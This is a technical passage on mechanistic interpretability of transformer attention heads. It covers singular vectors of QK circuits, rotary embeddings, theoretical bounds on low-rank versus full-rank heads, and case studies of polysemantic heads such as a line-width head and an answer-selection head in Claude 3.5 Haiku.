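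and the singular vectors of this matrix lie along (2, 1) and (1, −2), with singular values 1.6 and 0.4. The first is a blend that has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with both features. The second is a contrast, positive for one feature and negative for the other. Less overlap would not help here. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.01, two equally strong matches give singular vectors along the sum and the difference of the features. If one match is much stronger than the other, though, the first singular vector lies close to the stronger feature.

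Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigate when a head's singular vectors coincide with features. They prove that a head trained to respond to a single pair of features ends up with a rank-1 QK matrix. Its singular vectors are the two feature directions, corrected for correlations among all the features, and the correction vanishes if the features spread evenly in all directions. For several pairs, they rely on a toy model that learns the features and the head together. In one run, the model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to match 20 pairs. Training made the matched features nearly perpendicular to the others, and all the matched features lined up with singular vectors. But each pair had a different target strength, which avoids the tie in the example above. When the head had to match more pairs than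 it had dimensions, some features shared a pair of singular vectors. The evidence that features in real language models line up this way is so far indirect.

### One softmax or several

The first equation in this section shows that a head's score is always a sum of rank-1 scores. But the head itself is not a sum of rank-1 heads (heads with a d_head of 1), because each of those heads would apply its own softmax.

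Within a head, the softmax exponentiates the sum of the rank-1 scores. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the scores' effects multiply, and a token gets a large weight only if its combined score is high. The outputs of separate heads, by contrast, are added.

Suppose a head reads two properties of each token: whether it is French (+1) or English (−1), and whether it is a noun (+1) or a verb (−1). The query has the same two coordinates, which specify what kind of token to attend to. The score is the dot product times ln 3 (about 1.1), a factor chosen to give round percentages, and it is a form of rank 2. The table shows the attention weights for the French-noun query, (1, 1), when the text contains one token of each kind. The last column averages the two rank-1 heads, which corresponds to giving each of them half of the original OV circuit.

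| Token | Score | Rank-2 head | Rank-1 head for language | Rank-1 head for word class | Average of the rank-1 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French noun | 2.2 | 81% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| French verb | 0 | 9% | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| English noun | 0 | 9% | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| English verb | −2.2 | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Raising the factor above 1.1 would bring the rank-2 head's attention to the French noun as close to 100% as we like. But the average of the rank-1 heads would never exceed 50%, because the language head cannot distinguish a French noun from a French verb.

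For this one query, a better choice is a single rank-1 head that reads the sum of the two properties, which reproduces the 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% exactly. As with the matrix N earlier, the extra rank matters only because it lets the head apply different criteria for different queries. When the query is (1, −1), which specifies a French verb, the rank-2 head gives the French verb 81%, but the head that reads the sum gives the French verb and the English noun equal scores.

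A theorem by Tran and colleagues implies that no number of rank-1 heads can add up to exactly the same output as a head of higher rank. They prove that heads with different, nonzero scoring matrices are linearly independent, so their outputs cannot cancel out on every input unless each head's OV circuit is zero. If rank-1 heads did add up to a higher-rank head, subtracting that head from their sum would give such a cancellation. The theorem covers attention in which tokens can also attend to later tokens, and it does not rule out a close approximation. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-1 heads cannot approximate every real head well, and *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) proves that some matching tasks require a very large number of low-rank heads in a single layer.

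Unlike the QK circuit, the OV circuit can be split into rank-1 pieces without changing the head's output. Once the attention weights are known, that output is linear in W_O W_V, so it equals the summed output of 128 heads that share the original attention pattern and each have one rank-1 piece of the OV circuit. Each of these heads writes in a single direction, but its attention pattern still depends on a QK circuit of rank up to 128.

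### How rotary embeddings change the picture

Rotary position embeddings, which give a head a separate bilinear form for each distance between two tokens, work on pairs of coordinates. The head rotates each pair in its queries and keys by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score becomes

$$x_i^{\mathsf T}\, W_Q^{\mathsf T}\, R(j-i)\, W_K\, x_j$$

where R(j − i) rotates each pair of coordinates at that pair's own speed. Suppose one pair has coordinates (q₁, q₂) in the query and (k₁, k₂) in the key, and the rotation angle for the distance in question is α. The pair contributes

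$$\cos\alpha\,(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2) + \sin\alpha\,(q_2k_1 - q_1k_2)$$

At distance zero this is the ordinary dot product. In the usual scheme the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so three tokens away the cosine is −0.99, and features that raise the attention score at distance zero lower it by almost as much. Other pairs turn much more slowly and hardly change over short distances.

Rotary embeddings rotate coordinates in pairs, so the smallest possible rotary head has a d_head of 2. Its score usually has rank 2 at any given distance. It can have rank 1 if both query coordinates are multiples of one reading and both key coordinates are multiples of another. The score is then the product of the two readings and a cosine wave in the distance between the tokens. This is the closest rotary counterpart to a rank-1 head, and describing it requires both the two directions and the cosine wave.

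Even with rotation, a head reads only directions that W_Q and W_K already span. Sanyal and colleagues point out that R acts between the two small matrices, so the rank is at most d_head at every distance. They apply SVD only to the matrix for distance zero and call this a practical approximation. They suggest that a fuller method would either select complete rotary pairs or decompose the matrices for all distances together.

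Rotary embeddings also remove most of the freedom to change basis in the QK circuit. Yao and colleagues show that if all coordinate pairs turn at different speeds, only rotating and rescaling within each pair preserves the scores at every distance. With a d_head of 128, that leaves 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the OV circuit keeps its full freedom because the rotations are not applied to the values. In a rotary model, we can therefore meaningfully ask what each of the 64 pairs contributes to a score. But the pairs differ in how fast they turn, and nothing in the architecture requires each one to represent a single feature.

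### Three meanings of a head's rank

Statements about the rank of a head can refer to its weights, to what it uses on natural text, or to what a particular behaviour needs. These can be three different numbers. Take a head without rotary embeddings, with a d_head of 4 and the score

$$q_1k_1 + q_2k_2 + 5\,q_3k_3 + 0.001\,q_4k_4$$

The head's weights have rank 4. If k₃ is the same for every token, the third term adds the same amount to every key's score. This doesn't change the attention weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 6 and 5, for example, give the same weights as scores of 16 and 15. If the fourth term is also too small to matter, the head uses only rank 2 on natural text. If the first term connects the two halves of a split word and the second connects a line break with the previous one, each of these behaviours needs only rank 1.

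The rank of a trained head's weights is easy to compute but not very informative, because it is almost always d_head. To estimate the rank a head uses, Sanyal and colleagues multiply each singular value by a measure of how much real tokens vary along the two corresponding directions, then discard the terms with the smallest products. In the last four of the twelve layers of a RoBERTa-base language model tuned to answer questions about a passage, they kept an average of 29 of the 64 terms per head. The model's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell only from 83.01 to 82.85. When they applied the same threshold to four middle layers, the score fell to 52.23.

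Singular values alone were a poor guide to which terms to keep. On a second set of questions, ranking the middle layers' terms by singular value kept about ten more terms per head than the measure that takes variation into account, but the F1 score was 20.73 rather than 59.77. The full model scored 70.81.

That measure gives no weight to a term that varies with the key but is the same for every query, although such a term affects attention by adding a constant preference for certain keys. Kamath and colleagues found such preferences in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some heads generally tend to attend to names. The rank a head uses also depends on the text and on how much error a researcher will accept, so 29 is not a fixed property of those heads.

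The rank a behaviour needs is the hardest to measure and matters most for interpretation. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a query-side feature for "Mary" interacts with a key-side feature for the token after "Mary". Query-side and key-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle also interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, are weak. A rank-1 form could not produce this pattern, because in a 2-by-2 table of rank 1, the product of the two diagonal entries equals the product of the other two. If both matching pairs score highly, at least one cross term must be large. The researchers conclude that the rank is at least 2 and call even this a dramatic oversimplification, since several other interactions contribute.

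Such examples give a lower limit on the rank of one behaviour. A head's d_head is not an upper limit, because several heads may produce the behaviour together. Luger and colleagues call the interpretable units they hope to find in attention layers "attentional features". They think most of these may fit in rank 2 to 6, a range in which researchers have already interpreted features, but that some may need a rank close to d_head.

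## How much rank it takes to match one token with another

Many useful heads compare tokens with each other. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the head has to attend from "Mary" to the token that follows an earlier "Mary". In a text about Sally, it would have to attend from "Sally" to the token that follows an earlier "Sally". How much rank this takes depends on how many values the head has to tell apart and how reliably.

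### What a rank-1 score can and cannot match

A rank-1 head takes one reading a of the query token and one reading b of each key token, and the score is the product ab. Here are the attention weights for three key tokens whose readings are 1, 2 and 3:

| Query reading | Scores | Weight on b = 1 | Weight on b = 2 | Weight on b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| a = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
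| a = −2 | −2, −4, −6 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

As with the matrix M earlier, a query can only keep or reverse a single ranking of the keys, so the middle token never gets more than a third of the attention. Adding a bias to the query or the key doesn't help, because the keys are still ranked by b.

In a rank-1 head, only the tokens with the highest and lowest readings can receive the most attention. The head can therefore match two values, such as French with French and English with English, by giving them readings of 1 and −1, but it cannot match three.

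Rank 1 is enough for a rule about a fixed pair, such as "from a closing bracket, attend to an opening bracket". The query reading is large for closing brackets and zero for everything else, and the key reading is large for opening brackets. A head could match n values by adding n such rules, one per value, in its scores before the softmax. That would take rank n, so a head with a d_head of 128 could match only 128 values this way.

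### Packing many values into few dimensions

Much less rank is enough in principle. Place n values at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and use each value's point as both its query and its key. The score for two values is then the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are the same and at most cos(2π/n) if they differ, so the matching token always beats the others by at least

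$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

This gap is the margin. A rank-2 head can match any number of values, but the margin shrinks with the square of that number. If the margin is small, the head has to multiply its scores by a large factor before the softmax to clearly favor the matching token. The table shows the factor that gives the matching token 100 times the weight of the token with the next-highest score. In the rows for random directions, each value has a random unit vector, and the margin shown is the typical one.

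| Arrangement | Values | Dimensions | Margin | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 2 | 0.19 | 24 |
| Circle | 1,000 | 2 | 0.00002 | 233,000 |
| Random directions | 1,000 | 6 | about 0.06 | about 80 |
| Random directions | 1,000 | 64 | about 0.6 | about 8 |

The circle with 1,000 values would fail in practice even if the weights could grow that large. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding a single coordinate can change a score by 0.002, a hundred times the margin. Larger weights don't fix this because they increase the rounding error along with the margin.

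The circle also works only if each token has exactly one value. If a query on the ten-value circle combines values 0 and 2, their sum points at value 1, so the head attends to the wrong token. Random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the sum of two of them still scores close to 1 with each and much lower with almost every other direction.

The rank needed for matching therefore depends on the margin the head needs, the precision of its arithmetic and the number of values that can be present at once. It also depends on how many tokens the head has to attend to. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies a task in which each token lists q positions and the head must return the average of the vectors at those positions. It proves that the dimension a single head needs for a good approximation grows in proportion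 to q.

When each token has only one match, the head dimension needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, for suitable embeddings. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) proves this for m items whose embeddings are all perpendicular to one another. Each item gets a random signature of k entries, each +1 or −1, where k is the head dimension. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of the item it should attend to. The right pair scores exactly k, and wrong pairs score only on the order of √k. A head dimension proportional to log m is therefore enough to separate every right pair from every wrong one with high probability.

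Language models have more tokens and features than residual stream dimensions, so their embeddings overlap. Adler shows that, with this overlap, the combined dimension of a layer's heads must grow roughly in proportion to the number of relations divided by d_model. For a fixed combined dimension, many small heads do better than a few large ones, because fewer relations interfere with each other inside each head. Adler found the same advantage in a single transformer block trained on frozen GPT-2 embeddings.

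When each of m items has a single target, the total dimension in Adler's construction grows as (m log m)/d_model, and the best number of heads grows as m/d_model. Each head therefore has a dimension of order log m, so the construction is not an argument for rank-1 heads.

### A task that uses every dimension

So far the head has had to match values from a finite list. Matching becomes much harder when any direction can occur and the head has to find the most similar one. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, study this problem in its simplest form. The input is a query vector y and several candidate vectors, all of length 1 in d dimensions, and the layer must output the candidate nearest to y. For vectors of length 1,

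$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot y$$

so the nearest candidate is the one with the largest dot product. One head of rank d can find it. Its QK matrix is a large multiple of the identity matrix, so each score is a multiple of x·y and the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the highest. Its OV circuit copies the chosen vector. The same weights work for any number of candidates.

A layer of lower-rank heads does far worse. Amsel and colleagues prove this for just two candidates, perpendicular to each other and otherwise random. If the layer has H heads of rank r, its mean squared error is at least ε whenever

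$$H \lesssim \left(\frac{d}{r}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna's talk *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* gives d²⁰ heads as the rough requirement for an error of 0.05. For scale, a layer that always returns the average of the two candidates has an error of 0.5. The d²⁰ figure is informal and leaves out constants, including one in the exponent. For rank-1 heads, the published paper gives a more explicit exponent of 1/(4ε), or d⁵ heads at the same error. With d = 128, that is about 34 billion heads, up to a constant factor. The true requirement may be much higher, because the number of rank-1 heads that the paper shows to be sufficient is far larger.

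For errors smaller than about 1/d, the bound becomes exponential. The number of heads must exceed a constant times

$$2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

With d = 128, this is 2¹¹² for rank-1 heads and about 2⁹⁰ for heads of rank 6. It falls below 1 when r reaches about 61, so this theorem places no constraint on heads with half the full rank. A second theorem covers them with a more complicated function, which combines about 2d² nearest-neighbour problems with different biases. About 2d² full-rank heads can compute this function to any accuracy. With heads of rank r, either the number of heads or the size of their output weights must grow exponentially with d − r just to bring the error below 1/40.

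The first theorem allows each low-rank head to compute its attention weights by any function of the entire query and r readings of each key, and it gives every head a full-rank OV circuit. The rank-1 heads that Luger and colleagues have in mind also have rank-1 OV circuits, so they can do no better than the heads in the theorem. The theorem's definition of a head covers rotary embeddings too.

Real heads are far from full rank in the theorem's sense because d_head is much smaller than d_model, but the result still applies if we take d to be d_head. If the vectors to be compared lie in a 128-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, a head with a d_head of 128 can solve the task by acting as a multiple of the identity on that subspace. A rank-1 head can read from any direction in the residual stream, but it still reduces each of these vectors to one number. The lower bound therefore holds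 with d = 128, however wide the residual stream is.

### Why adding heads helps so little

With two candidates x₁ and x₂, the right choice depends only on the sign of (x₁ − x₂)·y. The proof is about how well a sum of heads can reproduce this sign, written as +1 or −1.

Amsel and colleagues break the switch into spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sine waves are to a circle, with higher degrees corresponding to higher frequencies. A sudden switch contains many frequencies. No direction is special in this task, so the contribution at each degree is spread evenly over all the harmonics of that degree. In 128 dimensions there are 357,632 harmonics of degree 3 and about 309 million of degree 5. A rank-1 head responds to only one direction of x₁ − x₂, so it can cover at most 4 dimensions of the space of degree-3 harmonics and at most 6 of the degree-5 space. The part of the switch that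 the heads together don't cover remains as error.

The same picture shows that a rough answer needs far fewer heads. Harmonics of degree 1 make up about 64% of the switch, and there are only 128 of them. When scores are very small, the softmax is almost linear, so 128 rank-1 heads, one for each dimension, can add up to the full dot product. One more head removes an unwanted constant term. Together, these 129 heads reduce the error from 0.5 to about 0.18. The huge numbers of heads in the theorem are needed to turn this gradual preference into a sharp choice, which a single full-rank head gets from its softmax.

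### What trained transformers do

Amsel and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on a version of the task with 16 random points in 64 dimensions. For each point, the model had to return the farthest point, because the nearest would have been the point itself. One-layer models learned the task accurately only when their heads had the full rank of 64. The preprint *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* reports that even 128 heads of rank 32 failed, although they had 64 times as many parameters as a single full-rank head.

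The full-rank heads in these one-layer models learned almost exactly the solution described above. Their QK matrices were close to a large multiple of the identity, with a negative sign because the task is to find the farthest point. Such a head has rank 64, but its rule can be described in one sentence. Networks with several layers and several heads found a different solution, which the researchers describe as less interpretable.

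Adding layers narrowed the gap between low-rank and full-rank models but did not close it. The best low-rank model, with five layers of rank-32 heads, did no better than the worst full-rank model, which had one layer and one head. In two-layer models, low-rank heads also became less accurate as the number of points grew, while full-rank heads stayed accurate for every number tested.

Rank also matters in a better-known task, in-context linear regression, where the prompt lists vectors together with the outputs of an unknown linear function and the model must predict the output for a new vector. Amsel and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on 20-dimensional vectors, keeping the number of parameters fixed. Models with 1 or 2 heads per layer, and therefore a higher rank per head, did much better than models with 8 or 16. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) found in *Customizing the Inductive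 Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* that 6-layer transformers with 8 heads per layer could not solve the task unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the vectors. When they replaced the QK matrix with matrices that have high rank but few parameters, the models did better than standard attention for the same amount of computation.

All these experiments use random input vectors that can point in any direction. The experiments confirm that rank can matter in deep networks that people know how to train, but they do not show that processing language requires high rank.

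### When depth or extra heads can replace rank

The lower bounds apply to a single attention layer. With two layers, Amsel and colleagues solve the two-candidate problem using only rank-1 heads. A random rank-1 head picks the right candidate slightly more than half the time, by a margin of order 1/√d. With enough heads, the majority is almost always right. The first layer collects the votes, and the second finds the candidate with the most votes and copies it. Because a head's output normally doesn't record which candidate it came from, the construction attaches a short label to each candidate so that the second layer can count the votes.

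The number of heads this takes is proportional to d³/ε². That is far better than exponential growth, but with d = 128 and an error ε of 0.05, it is still about 800 million times an unknown constant. Attaching labels barely helped the low-rank models that Amsel and colleagues trained, and they consider the construction mainly of theoretical interest.

It also works only for two candidates, whereas a full-rank head handles any number. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of fixed size whose heads have rank below d can approximate the nearest-neighbour function for every number of candidates, however many layers it has. If the conjecture is false, depth can make up for low rank. This would weaken the case for treating high rank as essential, but the resulting network might not be easier to interpret. They cite an older result showing that transformers with rank-1 heads can approximate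 very general functions if their depth is allowed to grow exponentially.

They also cite a result by Likhosherstov and colleagues that a rank of about log N is enough to produce any sparse attention pattern over N tokens, meaning one in which each token attends to only a few others. This seems to conflict with their own result, but the two are compatible because they concern different tasks. A pattern is the set of attention weights for one input, and if we know in advance which tokens should match, we can give the N tokens nearly perpendicular signatures. In the nearest-neighbour task, the head has to use one fixed set of weights to choose correctly among candidates that could lie in any direction.

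For some tasks, the number of heads matters more than their rank. Sanford and colleagues study a problem about triples of tokens that a single layer can solve only if the product of its head count, rank and numerical precision grows with the length of the text. Amsel and colleagues point out in their talk that this bound allows low rank if there are correspondingly more heads. Other tasks cannot be solved by raising the rank alone. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited dimension and precision, a single layer needs exactly m heads to compute whether the number of 1s among m bits is odd or even. Tesfaye et al. (2026), in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, found that models with two heads reliably learned to solve a problem on directed graphs with cycles, while models with one head struggled.

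### How far this supports the doubts about rank-1 heads

The theorem by Tran and colleagues left open whether sums of rank-1 heads can closely approximate every real head, and Luger and colleagues suspect that they cannot. Amsel and colleagues show that a single head with a d_head of 128 can compute at least one function that no practical number of rank-1 heads in the same layer can closely approximate, so the suspicion is right about what heads can do.

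It is less clear whether the result describes what trained heads do. The proof relies on inputs spread evenly over all directions, and Amsel and colleagues name the discrete nature of text as an open problem for their methods. If a real head only has to match values from a finite list, rank-1 heads can replace it, one for each value. For example, the key reading of a head for "Mary" can be 1 for "Mary", 0 for other names and −1 for a resting token at the start of the text, from which the head copies nothing. Its query reading is large and positive for "Mary" and large and negative for every other name. The query "Mary" then attends to the earlier "Mary", and all other names attend to the resting token. A thousand such heads can match a thousand names, provided that the matching name is present.

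This replacement approximates the original head well but explains it poorly. It turns one rule, "find the same name", into a thousand separate rules, much as the transcoder of Claude 3.5 Haiku turns addition into a lookup table. It also fails on any name without its own head, whereas the original head may handle new names if their queries and keys follow the same geometry.

The case for high rank is therefore strongest for heads that compare tokens by degrees of similarity along many directions at once, and weak for heads that connect fixed pairs. Heads that match items from a long list lie in between, because they need more than rank 1 to do so compactly, but the random directions in the table above suggest that a few dozen dimensions, or even six with larger weights, could be enough for a thousand values. None of these theorems shows that a head trained on text needs a rank close to d_head.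 Experiments that train low-rank replacements for real heads could test this.

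## Three different reasons why a head is hard to read

Researchers may be unable to describe what a head does for any of three reasons. The head may be polysemantic, carrying out several unrelated behaviours. It may perform only part of a behaviour, with other heads performing the rest (attention superposition). Or it may carry out a single behaviour that takes many dimensions to specify. Luger and colleagues separate these cases because finding better units than heads would remove the first two problems but not the third, since the behaviour would still need many dimensions.

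A QK circuit of rank 2 may combine two unrelated rules of rank 1 or implement a single rule that needs both dimensions, and we cannot tell which from the rank alone. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a rule that needs more than one dimension. In text with a fixed line width, some heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. These heads compare the number of characters so far, i, with the line width, k, and their score peaks when k is slightly larger than i. A rank-1 score could only favour the widest or the narrowest lines. The model instead places the values of i and k along curves in several dimensions, and the QK circuit rotates one curve so that each i lines up with a slightly larger k.

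### Polysemanticity without superposition

Luger and colleagues argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, whereas a neuron cannot. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream, so a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests writes the same direction for both. Later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. This is superposition, because Korean text is then represented only by a combination of neurons that each also represent other features. A head's OV circuit can write in up to d_head directions. If it uses a different direction for each behaviour, later layers can tell the behaviours apart from that head's output alone.

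We can test this on a toy head with two behaviours. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". Suppose the head's attention score is 10 from "776" to "1" and from "ability" to "interpret", and 0 for all other pairs. The head writes (1, 0) when it attends to the start of a year and (0, 1) when it attends to the start of a word. We compare it with a neuron that is active on both "776" and "ability" and writes (1, 1). The table shows what each adds to the stream in a text of five tokens: a start token, "1", "776", "interpret" and "ability".

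| Current token | Neuron | Toy head | Two rank-1 heads | Two rank-1 heads with a resting token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "776" | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "ability" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (0, 1) |

A later neuron with input direction (1, 0) can detect years from the toy head's output, but not from the earlier neuron's output. The toy head is therefore polysemantic without superposition.

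In the last two columns, we split the toy head into a year head and a word head. At "ability", the year head has no match, so its softmax spreads attention evenly over all five tokens and it copies a fifth of what it would copy from "1". Making the start token a resting token, as with the "Mary" heads earlier, removes this error. The two rank-1 heads then reproduce the original almost exactly.

The claim about neurons is slightly too strong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024 describes a one-layer model trained to keep most neurons inactive. One neuron responded to three unrelated kinds of text, and no other neuron was active to tell them apart. The model still made sensible predictions for each, because it combined the neuron's output with what was already in the residual stream. In a second model, where the MLP output replaced the residual stream, the researchers found a neuron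 that was weakly active on personal pronouns and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy". The model used the activation's strength to choose between continuations such as "was" and "acy".

A neuron's meanings can therefore be distinguishable without looking at other neurons, though these cases come from models under unusual pressure to be sparse. Even in these cases, the direction a neuron writes never shows which of its meanings applies, unlike the direction a head writes, which can.

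### Behaviours spread over several heads

The same *Circuits Updates* contains a toy model of attention superposition, in which two heads must represent five "true" attentional features. Each feature had a random OV matrix W_k and, for every sample, a random attention pattern A_k. Both were highly sparse, with most entries zero. The target was the sum of the five features' outputs, followed by a ReLU. The model received the five patterns and learned a single matrix that mixed them into two patterns and the five OV matrices into two.

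Let m_k be the pair of numbers that gives feature k's weight in each of the two heads, and let X contain the residual stream vectors as rows. Multiplying out the two heads gives, before the ReLU,

$$\text{output} = \sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} (m_k\cdot m_l)\; A_k\, X\, W_l^{\mathsf T}$$

The terms with k = l are the true features. In the other terms, one feature's attention pattern selects the tokens and another feature's OV matrix determines what is copied from them. These unwanted terms would vanish if the five vectors m_k were all perpendicular, but a plane has only two mutually perpendicular directions. If the vectors were evenly spaced around a circle, for example, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

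The five vectors in the trained model formed an arrangement much like those in the earlier toy models of superposition. The researchers tended not to see superposition when the OV matrices were dense. This makes sense because sparse matrices leave most entries of the unwanted terms at zero.

The toy model has no queries, keys or softmax, and Luger and colleagues doubt that such models capture anything that occurs in real heads. There is some evidence that a single computation can be spread across several real heads. About a quarter of the attention units that He and colleagues trained are spread over several heads. The weight components that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extracted from a small model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also typically span several heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces one feature to three heads in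 the same layer.

Luger and colleagues nevertheless know of no confirmed example in a large language model, though they are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that detect the end of a line do not qualify, because each head's own rule is readable. Gurnee and colleagues did find that one of these heads could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, and that several with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

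Polysemanticity and attention superposition can also occur together. The ICML 2026 paper *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers that learn to track several independent hidden factors, each in its own perpendicular subspace of the residual stream. The task determines only the total contribution the heads must make to each factor. Depending on the process, the number of heads and the course of training, a head may specialise in one factor, share a factor with other heads or contribute to several. Individual heads may then look uninterpretable even though together they perform a computation that theory predicts precisely.

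### The line width head

Luger and colleagues' clearest case of polysemanticity is an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues had studied it as one of the heads that compute the width of a line, which it does with help from character-counting heads in the layer before. When Luger and colleagues looked at its attention patterns on ordinary text, they found three behaviours:

- From a line break, it attends to an earlier line break, which is the behaviour already known.
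- From the last three digits of a year between 1000 and 1999, it attends to the "1".
- From a later part of a split word, it attends to an earlier part.

Tokens that look different to a person may produce similar vectors inside the head, so the three behaviours might be one. To check, the researchers collected the query, key and output for each of the token pairs that gave the largest head outputs. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the first few components separated the years, split words and line breaks into distinct clusters. The researchers had labelled the pairs by simple rules about the tokens, so the labels did not depend on the PCA.

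PCA is a limited test because vectors can differ along directions that have no effect on the attention score, and behaviours that overlap in the first few components may separate in others. Luger and colleagues use it only to generate hypotheses. Here it agreed with the attention patterns, and few of the examples they browsed fell outside the three behaviours, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. For future work, they propose testing this more directly by finding weights for three heads that each carry out one behaviour and checking that together they reproduce the original head, as the two rank-1 heads do for the toy head. They have not determined whether the head's polysemanticity involves superposition.

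Even for this simple head, knowing its behaviours did not give the researchers an exact rule. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Attention patterns and QK attributions on individual examples had suggested that the rule covered every year from 1000 to 1999. The attributions paired a key-side feature for the token "1" with a query-side feature for the three digits that follow. Neither showed the limit at 1986, because both describe examples one at a time.

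### The answer selection head

The best candidate for a single behaviour of high rank comes from earlier work on multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. In the heads that carried the answer, a key-side feature for correct answers raised the attention score, and raised it further when query-side features indicated that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers could change the model's answer by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option.

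This mechanism cannot fully explain how models answer such questions. If the options come before the question, the model processes them before the question, so it cannot yet mark one as correct. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* concludes from such prompts that Llama 3 models mainly use some other mechanism, though "correct answer" features may still help in particular cases.

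Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on ordinary text. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions, and the attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what it does. PCA gave one continuous cloud for the queries, the keys and the outputs, with no clusters.

Feature attributions were more informative. In every example, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched key-side features for content the model had marked as relevant with query-side features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. This description fits a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, but each involves different features. For instance, the query-side feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key-side feature for sentiment.

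The head might therefore have one behaviour or many behaviours of similar form. The researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that those weights map to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in contexts well beyond multiple choice. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, so the head's key projection brings them together. The query side gave a similar result. When the researchers ran this analysis on the line width head's years behaviour, the closest features were all about years.

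This is the main reason Luger and colleagues think the answer selection head has a single behaviour. They suspect that a good decomposition of the layer would keep the head as one high-rank attentional feature. But they are not fully convinced, because they have looked at only a handful of examples and do not know whether superposition is involved. More fundamentally, they have no description of the behaviour precise enough to test. A person or a model could check the head's examples for exceptions to a written rule, but for now Luger and colleagues can only observe that the examples so far fit the same loose template.

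The evidence that the head has high rank is weaker still. If the key projection made all the features for relevant content exactly parallel, the head could detect them with a single key-side reading. For the head to have high rank, the projected features must still differ in ways that affect the scores. For instance, some queries might give higher scores to sentiment labels and others to correct answers. Luger and colleagues don't estimate how much rank the head uses. The similarity of the projected features is also uncertain evidence about rank, because angles between keys can depend on the choice of basis, as Yao and colleagues showed. Comparing which queries give each feature a high score would avoid this problem.

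### A test for irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, offer a formal way to decide whether a feature needs several dimensions. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector f to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift f so that its coordinates divide into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

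- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** the inputs divide into two kinds that do not overlap, and on one kind b is always zero, so a alone describes the feature there.

Latitude and longitude are a separable pair, because knowing one gives little information about the other. A dog's breed is a mixture if each breed has its own direction, since only one breed applies at a time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture under any rotation is irreducible.

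A circle is the simplest irreducible feature. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 0.6, its second must be 0.8 or −0.8. The coordinates are therefore not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. The circle is also not a mixture, because no line contains a substantial share of it.

Real data never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two measurements. The first is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A high value means the feature is far from separable. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any one line. A low value means the feature is far from a mixture.

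Among 1,000 clusters of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, the clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on these measurements. When plotted, each formed a circle with its members in order.

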